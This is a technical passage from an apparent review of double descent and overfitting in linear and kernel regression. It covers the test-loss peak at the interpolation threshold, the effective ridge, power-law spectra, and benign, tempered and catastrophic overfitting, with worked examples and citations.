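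In the equal-variance model with random selection, the test loss never falls before the threshold, so the model lacks the initial U-shape of the usual double descent curve. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, attributes this to the model being too simple. Bach also objects that most of the analysis by Hastie and colleagues compares different prediction problems at different values of p, and so does not trace a double descent curve for any one of them. Bach instead keeps one problem fixed, with features of unequal variance, and gives the model p random mixtures of all the features. A random mixture draws mostly on the high-variance features, so a few mixtures can capture much of the signal. In an example with 200 observations and 400 features, the test loss falls, rises to a peak at p = 200, and then falls again.

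## The test-loss peak in regressions on real data

The formulas for Gaussian features predict a peak in test loss near p = n. Real features are not Gaussian, and real labels are rarely a linear function of them. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) looked for the peak using ordinary linear regression on three public datasets: California Housing, Diabetes, and World Health Organization life expectancy data. Each dataset has a fixed number of features, so the experiments varied the number of training examples n instead of p. In all three, the test loss rose sharply at p = n.

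Varying n keeps the prediction problem the same along the curve, so the peak cannot come from a change in the features or in the effective noise. The peak also means that when n is just below p, adding training data increases the test loss.

### Three factors in the prediction error

The peak can be explained for a single training set, without assuming any distribution. Let w be the weights of the best possible linear model, and write the training labels as y = Φw + e, where e holds the errors that even this model makes on the training examples. Since ŵ = Φ⁺y, the fitted prediction for a new example with feature vector φ differs from the best linear prediction by

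φᵀ(ŵ − w) = φᵀ(Φ⁺Φ − I)w + φᵀΦ⁺e.

The first term comes from the lost signal and is zero when p ≤ n and Φ has full rank. Substituting Φ⁺ = VS⁺Uᵀ turns the second term into a sum over the nonzero singular values:

φᵀΦ⁺e = Σ_r (1/s_r)(φ·v_r)(u_r·e),

where u_r and v_r are the columns of U and V that go with s_r. Each term in the sum is a product of three factors:

- 1/s_r is large if the training features vary little along the direction v_r.
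- φ·v_r is large if the new example lies far along that direction.
- u_r·e is large if the errors of the best linear model line up with the little variation that the training set has there.

In the earlier example with two training examples, the weak singular value was 0.1, the label errors were 0.1 and −0.1, and the new feature vector was (1, −1). The three factors are 10, 1.41 and 0.141, and their product is 2, which matches the prediction error found earlier. If the weak singular value were 1, the error would be 0.2. If the new feature vector were (1, 1), or if both label errors were +0.1, the term would be zero.

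If the errors in e are independent with variance τ², squaring the sum and averaging over errors and new examples gives τ²‖Σ^(1/2)Φ⁺‖², the same contribution of noise to the test loss as in the earlier sections.

### Removing one factor at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues then removed each factor separately. To remove the first, they set all singular values of the training features below a cutoff to zero, which replaces a very large 1/s with zero. To remove the second, they projected the test examples onto the leading singular directions of the training features. To remove the third, they fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every label with that model's prediction, which made the relationship exactly linear. Removing any one factor prevented the peak in all three real datasets and a synthetic one, although the peak sometimes only shrank with the first two changes, according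 to the web version of *Double Descent Demystified*.

The algebra guarantees part of this result, since the sum is zero for any dataset if e = 0. The experiments show that all three factors occur together in ordinary tabular data.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. In another experiment in the web version, the researchers altered the training data so that the errors lined up with the smallest singular value. Test loss rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, while training loss stayed the same.

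Besides label noise and missing features, the errors in e can come from a nonlinear relationship that a linear model cannot express, so they need not be random.

Far above the threshold, the test loss was low for California Housing and Diabetes but not for the WHO data. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the lost signal.

### Why the smallest singular value is lowest at p = n

Suppose the training examples arrive one at a time. The first example shows variation in a single direction. The second usually points partly along the first, so only part of its length lies in a new direction. Each later example overlaps more with the directions already covered. When n reaches p, only one new direction is left, and the last example is unlikely to have a large component in it. After that, there are no new directions, and each further example adds variation to the existing ones.

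If Φ keeps full rank as training examples are added, its smallest nonzero singular value is never lower than at n = p. When n ≤ p, this value is the length of the shortest combination of training feature vectors whose squared coefficients sum to 1. An extra example allows more combinations, so the shortest one cannot become longer. When n ≥ p, it is the minimum of ‖Φv‖ over weight vectors v of length 1. An extra example adds a squared term to ‖Φv‖², so the minimum cannot fall.

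In the two-parameter example, the first row (1, 0.9) alone has a singular value of 1.35. Adding the row (0.9, 1) lowers the smallest singular value to 0.10. A third row of (1, −1) would raise it to 1.42.

### Label noise and peaks in deep networks

In deep networks, researchers can increase the errors in e by corrupting labels. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained image classifiers and translation models of many sizes. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off without peaking around the size at which the networks could just fit the training set. When they gave some training images random wrong labels, this plateau became a peak. For one family of classifiers, 5% label noise was enough to produce the peak. They also found peaks without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and in translation.

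In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), test error usually fell steadily with network size, and a peak appeared only with more label noise. The paper's explanation is that variance rises and then falls as the network grows, while bias falls throughout, so test error peaks only if variance at some point rises faster than bias falls. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023) also concludes that noisy data strongly influence whether a peak occurs. But *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) confirms the peak on CIFAR-100 with uncorrupted labels and links it to the complexity of the dataset.

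Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause of the peak is a mismatch between the model and the data, and that label noise is only one way to increase that mismatch. They imagine replacing the random wrong labels with labels from a deterministic rule that looks random to the network. The labels would then have no noise, but the peak would be the same. This agrees with the linear decomposition, in which only the errors of the best available model matter. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Henighan and colleagues had found a peak in small autoencoders, although the labels were exact copies of the inputs.

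These experiments do not test the linear formulas directly, because the classifiers minimised cross-entropy rather than squared error and their threshold was not at p = n. Nakkiran and colleagues located the threshold by the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They believe similar mechanisms operate in linear models and deep networks, but leave the question open. The November 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* says a complete theory is still elusive.

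The peak may also matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest that regularisation, including early stopping, may explain its absence.

### Is the number of parameters the right axis?

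Double descent is the pattern in which test loss peaks near the interpolation threshold and falls again beyond it. Its apparent conflict with the classical view that test loss is a U-shaped function of model complexity depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters. Critics of this measure argue that the second descent disappears with a better one.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the experiments with which Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal popularised double descent in 2019. One experiment used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once that tree was fully grown, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second descent began exactly at this switch. When Curth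 and colleagues varied only the number of leaves or only the number of trees, they obtained a U-shaped or steadily falling curve.

In linear regression, the switch is less obvious. When p > n, the minimum-norm weights lie in the span of the n columns of V, so ŵ = Vb for a vector b with n entries. The equation Φŵ = y becomes (ΦV)b = y, which has a single solution. Minimum-norm regression is therefore equivalent to first constructing n new features, the coordinates along the columns of V, from the training features without using the labels, and then fitting n weights to them by ordinary least squares. Beyond the threshold, adding parameters changes these new features but not the number of fitted weights, which stays at n.

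Curth and colleagues separated the two effects in regressions on 10,000 MNIST images, using randomly generated features. They varied the number of fitted components (new features that receive a weight) independently of the number of excess features, which only help to construct the components. Test error was U-shaped in the number of components when the number of excess features was fixed, and it fell as they added excess features to a fixed number of components. They could move the peak, remove it or create several by choosing when to switch from adding components to adding excess features. A second descent also occurred in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

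Curth and colleagues then measured complexity by the effective number of parameters used on new inputs. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights φᵀΦ⁺. The effective number is n times the average squared length of this weight vector over new inputs, which equals n‖Σ^(1/2)Φ⁺‖². It is therefore proportional to the test loss that label noise adds. When they plotted test error against it, the double descent curves folded back into U-shapes.

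Others measure complexity by the norm of the fitted weights. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, later published as *The φ Curve*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression and random-feature models, in which a fixed random layer produces the features. They found no double descent but did find a phase transition, with test loss following one curve of the norm below the threshold and a different curve above it. In the random-feature models, test loss above the threshold rises almost linearly with the norm, so it falls as added parameters lower the norm.

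The worked example from the previous section, with 40 training examples and randomly chosen features, shows the effect of both measures. The theorem's ingredients give these averages:

| Parameters p | Effective parameters on new inputs | Squared norm of the weights | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 42 | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 1,520 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 1,600 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
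| 60 | 84 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 41 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

On each side of the threshold, test loss rises with both the effective number of parameters and the norm, but neither determines it alone. Models with 20 and 80 parameters have almost the same effective number, yet the larger model has about half the test loss. Models with 10 and 100 parameters have almost the same norm, and again the larger one has a much lower test loss.

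The comparison can also go the other way. Suppose that the features have equal variance, the model includes all of them, and only n varies. For n < p, the large-sample formulas split the test loss into a lost signal a = ‖w‖²(1 − n/p) and a noise contribution b = σ²/(1 − n/p). The test loss is L = a + b, and the squared norm of the fitted weights is N = ‖w‖² − σ² + b − a. Since ab = ‖w‖²σ² for every n,

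L² = (N − ‖w‖² + σ²)² + 4‖w‖²σ².

This is a hyperbola. For n > p, the relation is the straight line L = N − ‖w‖² + σ². Wang and colleagues plot both for p = 500, ‖w‖² = 10 and σ² = 1. With these values, the squared norm is 11 at about n = 384, where the test loss is 6.6, and again at n = 1,000, where the test loss is 2. At equal norm, the underparameterised model is now better because it has more data.

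The objection therefore changes what the horizontal axis means but not the formulas. For given n, p and feature distribution, the predicted test loss is the same whichever complexity measure is on that axis. Curth and colleagues describe their work as complementary to the exact analyses, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the norm is the best measure of complexity. Someone who adds features and uses minimum-norm least squares will still see the peak at p = n, because the method stops adding fitted components there. But the peak does not show that test loss improves as a model becomes more complex in every sense. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible.

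### Peaks by design

The shape of the curve also depends on the features. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, studied linear regression in which the labels depend only on the features included so far, so a new feature never supplies missing signal. They proved that adding a feature below the threshold never lowers the expected test loss, whatever the distribution of the data. The weights that a prediction gives to the training labels form the shortest vector z with Φᵀz = φ. Each new feature adds another equation, so the shortest solution cannot become shorter and the loss from noise cannot fall.

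Above the threshold, the test loss can follow any sequence of rises and falls from n + 8 features onward if the independent features have a suitable distribution. The basic version of this theorem assumes that the true weights are zero, so the test loss comes entirely from noise. A second version allows random true weights with sufficiently small variance.

Chen and colleagues make the test loss fall by adding a Gaussian feature with a suitable variance, and make it rise by adding a feature whose distribution has three peaks, at −μ, 0 and μ. If all training examples fall in the middle peak, the model estimates the feature's weight from small values. It then multiplies that weight by a much larger value when it makes a prediction for a new example from an outer peak. This is rare, but moving the outer peaks further out can make the average test loss as large as desired.

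The test loss can also have several peaks if the Gaussian features have unequal variances. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) shows how to produce any number of descents this way, even with noiseless labels, and derives the exact curves. But Chen and colleagues note that such complicated curves rarely occur unless they are deliberately constructed. They conclude that the curves seen in practice reflect properties of typical data together with the solutions that learning algorithms favour.

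## Features with a power-law spectrum

Most datasets have both strong and weak features, whereas all features in the equal-variance model are equally strong. When feature strengths differ, the lost signal and the error caused by noise above the interpolation threshold depend on the eigenvalues λ_i of Σ.

If the model includes every feature the target depends on, possibly infinitely many, then the effective noise is just σ², and simple formulas describe the training and test loss when n and the number of features are large. Several groups derived these formulas independently, using random matrix theory or statistical physics. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reviews the results and rederives them in a few lines of algebra.

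### The effective ridge

Ridge regression minimises the training loss plus a penalty ρ‖ŵ‖². Its solution is

ŵ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nρI)⁻¹y,

which approaches the minimum-norm solution Φ⁺y as ρ falls to zero. With unlimited data, the fitted weight along direction i would be

ŵ_i = w_i · λ_i/(λ_i + ρ).

The penalty barely changes the weights in directions whose variance is much larger than ρ. It shrinks the other weights almost to zero, because a weight on a low-variance feature reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty.

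With only n examples, the fitted weights differ from one training set to the next. Their average has the same form, but with a larger number κ in place of ρ. This effective ridge κ solves

κ(1 − df1/n) = ρ, where df1 = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

The effective dimension df1 counts the directions that the model fits, with a partly fitted direction counting as a fraction. If ρ = 0 and p < n, the solution is κ = 0 and there is no shrinkage. If ρ = 0 and p > n, κ takes the positive value at which df1 = n. It cannot be zero, because df1 would then equal p, which exceeds n.

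Limited data acts like a penalty because n examples can distinguish at most n directions. In a small training set, some combination of the other features always resembles feature i, and the minimum-norm fit assigns part of w_i to that combination. That share is larger when feature i is weak, because stronger features can produce the same predictions with smaller weights. The misassigned parts have random signs, so they cancel in the average over training sets, leaving a smaller average weight on feature i.

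A short calculation gives the amount of shrinkage. Let M = ΦΦᵀ + nρI, and write column i of Φ as √λ_i z, where z is a vector of n standard Gaussians. On average, the share of w_i that ends up on feature i is the mean of λ_i zᵀM⁻¹z. Let M_i be the matrix M without the contribution of feature i, so that M = M_i + λ_i zzᵀ. The standard formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

λ_i zᵀM⁻¹z = λ_i zᵀM_i⁻¹z / (1 + λ_i zᵀM_i⁻¹z).

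Since z is independent of M_i, zᵀM_i⁻¹z is close to Tr(M_i⁻¹) when n is large. Removing one feature barely changes this trace, so zᵀM_i⁻¹z is also close to Tr(M⁻¹). Setting κ = 1/Tr(M⁻¹) turns the share into λ_i/(λ_i + κ). The shares of all the features add up to Tr(M⁻¹ΦΦᵀ) = n − nρ/κ. This sum is also df1, so κ satisfies df1 = n − nρ/κ.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, call λ_i/(λ_i + κ) the learnability of direction i. In an overparameterised model without a penalty, the learnabilities sum to n, and the feature variances determine how that total is divided among the directions.

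Weak features also act directly as a penalty. Two different examples have nearly unrelated values of the many weak features, so these features add little to the off-diagonal entries of ΦΦᵀ. They add roughly their total variance to each diagonal entry. Their contribution is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is what a ridge penalty adds.

### Formulas for the two losses

The test loss depends on κ and on a second effective dimension, df2 = Σ_i λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)²:

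test loss = [Σ_i κ²λ_i w_i²/(λ_i + κ)² + σ²] / (1 − df2/n).

The sum in the numerator is the loss from shrinkage. The average fitted weight falls short of w_i by a fraction κ/(λ_i + κ), and an error in that weight affects predictions in proportion to the variance λ_i. The denominator accounts for variation between training sets, which contributes a fraction df2/n of the test loss. Atanasov and colleagues show that averaging the weights from many independent training sets of size n would remove this contribution but leave κ and the shrinkage unchanged.

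The training loss is

training loss = (1 − df1/n)² × test loss.

Leverage explains this relation. If a model fitted without an example has prediction error e on it, adding the example to the training set pulls the fit towards its label and reduces the error to (1 − h)e, where h is the example's leverage. The leverages of the n examples add up to about df1. In high dimensions Gaussian examples have nearly equal leverage, so each has h ≈ df1/n, and squaring the errors gives the formula. Without a penalty and below the threshold, df1 = p, so the ratio of test to training loss is about 1/(1 − p/n)², as found earlier.

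Above the threshold, both the training loss and 1 − df1/n fall to zero as the penalty vanishes. Their ratio still has a useful limit:

test loss ≈ n‖(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y‖² / (Tr (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹)².

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the training set, so one can estimate the test loss of an interpolating model even though its training loss is zero.

Equal variances provide a check on the formulas. If all p eigenvalues are 1 and ρ = 0, then df1 = p/(1 + κ). For p > n, setting this equal to n gives κ = p/n − 1, and df2/n = n/p. The test loss becomes

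‖w‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(1 − n/p).

This matches the earlier large-sample limits because σ²/(1 − n/p) = σ²(1 + n/(p − n)). In the earlier example with 40 training examples, all 100 features, ‖w‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, κ is 1.5 and the average fitted weight is 40% of the true one. The approximate test loss is 0.6667, and the exact test loss is 0.6671.

### Solving the power-law case

Now let λ_i = i^−(1+α) with infinitely many features, no penalty, and independent true weights of variance σ_w². Averaged over these weights, the numerator's sum is σ_w² times

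Σ_i κ²λ_i/(λ_i + κ)² = κ(df1 − df2).

Because df1 = n, this equals nκ(1 − df2/n), and the last factor cancels the denominator of the test loss. For any spectrum, the average test loss of an overparameterised model without a penalty is therefore

σ_w² nκ + σ²/(1 − df2/n).

To find κ, replace the sum in df1 by an integral:

n = Σ_i 1/(1 + κi^(1+α)) ≈ ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + κx^(1+α)) = κ^(−1/(1+α)) · (π/(1+α))/sin(π/(1+α)).

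Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, show that the sum and the integral differ by at most 1, so the error is unimportant for large n. Solving for κ gives

κ = k n^−(1+α), with k = [(π/(1+α))/sin(π/(1+α))]^(1+α).

For any spectrum, the other effective dimension, df2, is the derivative of κ·df1 with respect to κ. For a power-law spectrum, df1 is proportional to κ^(−1/(1+α)), so df2 = df1 · α/(1 + α) and 1 − df2/n = 1/(1 + α). Mallinar and colleagues found the same factor by cancelling fairly complex terms and suspected that a simpler derivation existed.

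The average test loss is therefore

σ_w² k n^−α + (1 + α)σ².

The lost signal falls as a power of n. The loss from noise, including the noise in the fresh label, stays at (1 + α)σ² however large the training set. For α = 1, k is π²/4 ≈ 2.47. With σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the losses are:

| Training examples n | Effective ridge κ | Lost signal | Loss from noise | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.267 |
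| 100 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A model that always predicts zero would have a test loss of 1.655. The test loss has no peak at any n, because a model with infinitely many features is always above the interpolation threshold.

With 100 examples, the model learns 98% of the weight in direction 10, half of it in direction 64, 29% in direction 100 and 0.4% in direction 1,000. The first 100 directions account for only about 64 of the 100 units of learnability, and later directions account for the rest.

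The decay exponent affects the two parts of the test loss in opposite ways:

| α | Share of signal lost at n = 100 | Increase in n that halves the lost signal | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 1,024-fold | 1.1σ² |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4-fold | 1.5σ² |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2-fold | 2σ² |
| 2 | 0.015% | 1.4-fold | 3σ² |

When the spectrum falls slowly, noise adds little to the test loss, but the signal takes many samples to learn. Under the weight prior, changing α also changes the target, so the table does not compare different models of the same task.

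The Laplace kernel decreases exponentially with the distance between two inputs. Mallinar and colleagues note that if the inputs fill a d-dimensional surface, the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d), so α = 1/d. They give the same exponent for the tangent kernel of fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere. When d = 10, halving the lost signal would take about a thousand times as much data, but fitting the label noise would add only about a tenth of σ² to the test loss.

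### From falling loss to a plateau

For small n the test loss falls almost as if the labels had no noise, and later it levels off. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) analysed this crossover in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* and used it to explain why some researchers had found that the loss of kernel methods falls much faster with n than classical theory predicts. Those researchers had studied noiseless labels, while the classical results assume noisy labels and a well-chosen penalty.

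In the power-law model, the lost signal falls below the added cost of noise, ασ², at about

n = (kσ_w²/(ασ²))^(1/α).

This is about 250 examples for α = 1 and σ² = 0.01, about 25,000 for α = 1 and σ² = 0.0001, and about 570,000 for α = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01. The loss can therefore fall steadily over the observed range of n even when the labels are noisy, and the plateau may lie beyond any available dataset. Cui and colleagues also show that shrinking the penalty at the right rate as n grows removes the plateau.

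### Error in the weights and error in the predictions

In the equal-variance model, the plain and covariance-weighted norms of the pseudoinverse are identical. With a power-law spectrum, they behave very differently.

The calculation of κ already contains the plain norm. When ρ = 0, M = ΦΦᵀ and the trace of its inverse is ‖Φ⁺‖², so

‖Φ⁺‖² ≈ 1/κ = n^(1+α)/k.

This grows without limit. For α = 1 it is about 4,050 at n = 100 and about 405,000 at n = 1,000. The covariance-weighted norm follows from the test loss. Fitting noise adds ασ², so

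‖Σ^(1/2)Φ⁺‖² ≈ df2/(n − df2) = α,

which is 1 at both sample sizes. With σ² = 0.01 and 100 examples, noise therefore adds about 40 to the squared error of the weights but only 0.01 to the test loss.

The two errors occur mostly in different directions. Along direction i, noise adds about

σ²λ_i / ((n − df2)(λ_i + κ)²)

to the squared error of the weight, and λ_i times as much to the test loss. For α = 1 and n = 100, this gives:

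| Direction i | Added squared weight error, in units of σ² | Added test loss, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| 64 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.0000003 |
| All directions | 4,050 | 1 |

The first 64 directions contain only about 18% of the weight error but account for about 82% of the added test loss, because new examples vary little along the remaining directions.

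The plain norm of the weights grows with n because the model must use weaker directions to fit the noise in each additional example. Changing a prediction along a weak direction takes a large weight, but new examples vary just as little along those directions, so the large weights add little to the test loss. The mismatch between training and new examples that causes the double descent peak is therefore much smaller here.

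The model can therefore predict accurately without learning the weights accurately. Under the weight prior, the sum of the squared true weights is infinite, and no finite training set could recover them all. The test loss still comes close to its lowest possible value because nearly all of those weights have little effect on the labels.

### Targets that rely more on strong or weak directions

The weight prior makes the signal in direction i proportional to λ_i. In a real task, the target may rely more on the strong directions than this, or less. Suppose instead that the signal λ_i w_i² falls as i^−b, with b above 1 so that its total is finite. Without noise, the test loss then falls as n to the power −c, where c is

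the smaller of b − 1 and 2(1 + α).

Independent weights correspond to b = 1 + α, which gives the earlier exponent α.

The two candidates come from different parts of the spectrum. The model learns almost nothing in directions whose index is well beyond n, and the total signal in those directions falls as n^−(b−1). In the strongest directions, the model misses a fraction of about κ/λ_i of each weight. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to κ², which falls as n^−2(1+α). The loss that falls more slowly dominates for large n.

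A target that depends only on direction 1 shows the limit on how fast the loss can fall. With α = 1 and a true weight of 1, the test loss is about 2κ², or roughly 10⁻⁷ at n = 100. Ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of 10,000, so the exponent is 4. No target gives a larger exponent with these features, because the minimum-norm solution always assigns some of the signal to weaker directions.

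When b − 1 is the smaller number, the exponent depends on the target and the order of the directions but not on α. Two models with different spectra can then improve at the same rate, even if one has a lower loss at every n.

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, obtained the same rule by a different method. They drew target functions from a Gaussian distribution defined by one kernel and fitted them with a second kernel. For training inputs on a regular grid, they proved that the exponent is the smaller of two numbers corresponding to b − 1 and 2(1 + α). If a Laplace kernel both generates and fits the target, the exponent is 1/d in d dimensions. If a Gaussian kernel, whose functions are much smoother, generates the target and a Laplace kernel fits it, the exponent rises to its limit of 2(1 + 1/d).

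In simulations by Spigler and colleagues with random points on a sphere, the measured exponents approached these values as n grew. The features of a Laplace kernel are not independent Gaussians, so this agreement suggests that the rates do not depend on the exact Gaussian assumption. Spigler and colleagues attribute the rates to the distance between neighbouring training points, which shrinks equally fast for random points and for a grid.

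### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An interpolating model fits all the noise in its training labels, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does as the training set grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the harm disappears entirely, which they call benign overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues added two further categories, based on the limit of the expected test loss for noisy labels. In the Gaussian model, the limit of df2/n determines the category:

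| Overfitting | Test loss as n grows | Limit of df2/n | Example spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | approaches σ² | 0 | 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) |
| Tempered | approaches a finite value above σ² | between 0 and 1 | i^−(1+α) |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | 1 | e^(−i/10) |

Without a penalty, the learnabilities always add up to n, and df2 is the sum of their squares. If the model learns n directions completely and the others not at all, df2 also equals n and noise makes the test loss infinite, as in regression with p = n. When the model instead learns a very large number of directions very slightly, df2 is close to zero and noise adds little to the test loss.

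A power-law spectrum lies between these extremes because its learnabilities keep the same profile as n grows, but stretched over more directions. With the exponential spectrum e^(−i/10), only a few dozen directions are partly learned, however large n is, and df1 − df2 stays near 10. The loss from noise is then about nσ²/10, which is 10σ² for 100 examples and 100σ² for 1,000.

Mallinar and colleagues tested the power-law prediction on Gaussian features with 10,000 directions and label noise of variance 1. As n grew, the test loss approached 1 + α for a range of exponents. They also fitted pure noise using standard kernels with no penalty. The Laplace kernel's loss levelled off, while the Gaussian kernel's loss eventually rose without limit, though in higher dimensions the rise began only at larger n. They proved that overfitting is catastrophic if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−ln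 i), but left open whether this holds for every decay faster than a power law.

### Where the noise can hide

Bartlett and colleagues described the conditions for benign overfitting with two measures of the tail of the spectrum beyond direction k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions have equal variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the first k at which r_k reaches a certain fixed multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, as long as k* is not too large a fraction of n, noise adds about

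σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the test loss, up to constant factors. The term k*/n is the ordinary cost of fitting the k* strong directions. The term n/R_k* is the cost of hiding the remaining noise in the tail, which is small if the tail contains many more than n directions of similar variance.

For a power-law spectrum, r_k is about k/α. The index k* is therefore proportional to n, so k*/n does not shrink as the training set grows. This proves that the overfitting is not benign, without relying on the large-n formulas. Bartlett and colleagues' result covers many non-Gaussian features and holds at finite n, but it has unspecified constants and so does not give the value (1 + α)σ². The formula that Mallinar and colleagues use does give this value, although its derivation is not fully rigorous.

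With a fixed infinite spectrum, benign overfitting needs eigenvalues that fall almost too slowly to have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, among spectra of the form i^−a ln^−c(i + 1), only those with a = 1 and c > 1 are benign. Even then, the added loss in the table's example falls only roughly as 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel in a fixed dimension with such a spectrum.

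Benign overfitting is much easier if the number of features grows faster than n. Suppose there are 100 training examples, five strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001, and the target uses only the strong ones. The effective ridge is about 0.01, so the model misses about 1% of each strong weight. Df2 is about 5.8, and fitting the noise exactly adds only 0.06σ² to the test loss. Ordinary least squares on the five strong features alone, which doesn't fit the labels exactly, would add 0.05σ². The weak directions absorb almost all the noise but add very little to the test loss, even though they contain a sixth of the total feature variance.

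The same happens when a power law is flatter than 1/i and the number of features is finite. Atanasov and colleagues show that df2/n then falls as a power of n/p. The equal-variance model is the extreme case, with df2/n = n/p. Whether overfitting counts as benign or tempered therefore depends on whether the number of features grows with the amount of data or the task stays fixed. Mallinar and colleagues consider a fixed task more realistic.

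The usual definitions also keep the noise level fixed as n grows. Simon and colleagues argue that even small noise then eventually dominates, because the lost signal keeps shrinking. They instead keep the noise variance proportional to the lost signal, and an exact fit can then be the best choice even with noisy labels. Their analysis describes an interpolating model whose test error is still far above the level where it eventually settles under tempered overfitting.

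Neural networks show patterns similar to those of the power-law model. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers to fit a two-class version of CIFAR-10 exactly, after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping more labels raised the test error, and this effect persisted as the training set grew. The error neither approached zero nor rose to chance level, which would be catastrophic overfitting for a classifier. Stopping training early brought the networks closer to benign behaviour. The theorem for the power-law model does not cover these results, because the networks were classifiers that learned their own features.

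Even for linear models, the conclusions depend on minimising the Euclidean norm of the weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies interpolation with other norms and recovers Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for the Euclidean norm. If the sum of the absolute weights is minimised instead, whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the features are Gaussian.

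### Where a power-law spectrum could come from

The theory takes the power law as given. Two papers from 2025 ask how one could arise in a nonlinear model.

Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, assume that the input vectors are Gaussian and that the variance of coordinate j falls as j^−a. They consider kernels that are polynomials in the inner product of two input vectors. The features of such a kernel are products of coordinates, so their variances are roughly products of the coordinate variances. For example, the product of coordinates j and l has a variance proportional to (jl)^−a. The number of pairs with jl at most L grows only slightly faster than L, so the m-th largest of these variances falls as m^−a, apart from logarithmic factors. For a above 1, the kernel's eigenvalues therefore fall with essentially the same exponent as the coordinate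 variances, even though the features are nonlinear in the inputs.

They also consider input variances that fall more slowly, with a below 1. The amount of data needed then depends on an effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance, rather than on the number of inputs d. With 10,000 inputs and a = 0.5, the effective dimension is only about 200. If all inputs had equal variance, it would be 10,000, and learning the quadratic part of a target would take on the order of d² examples.

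Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue that the data cannot be the only source of the power law. If it were, different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar power laws, but measurements of trained networks show different ones. Their random matrix model for the features of trained networks adds two sources: the optimiser becomes less random during training, and the structure of the model restricts the directions its eigenvectors can take. They compared the model with tangent kernels of three image classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, before and after training. Near zero, the density of eigenvalues fell off much more sharply than a power law.

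If Hodgkinson and colleagues are right, the exponent α has to be measured separately for each architecture, and possibly at each stage of training. One measurement could be used for every model trained on a dataset if α depended only on the data.

Predictions can be inaccurate even when the power law is measured correctly. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the formulas can fail for kernels on low-dimensional inputs, whose features are far from independent Gaussians. They also note that it is unclear whether one can always take the number of features to infinity before removing the penalty, as in the power-law solution. In their simulations with 10,000 Gaussian features and a very small penalty, the theory closely matched the measured losses.

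## A model with fewer parameters than the data has features

The power-law formulas so far apply to a model that has every feature the target depends on. Its test loss depends on the spectrum and the number of examples, but not on the size of the model. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and a small one eventually stops improving however much data it gets. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solves a linear model that includes this limit, in which the number of parameters, the number of examples and the number of features in the data are separate quantities.

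### Hidden features and random mixtures

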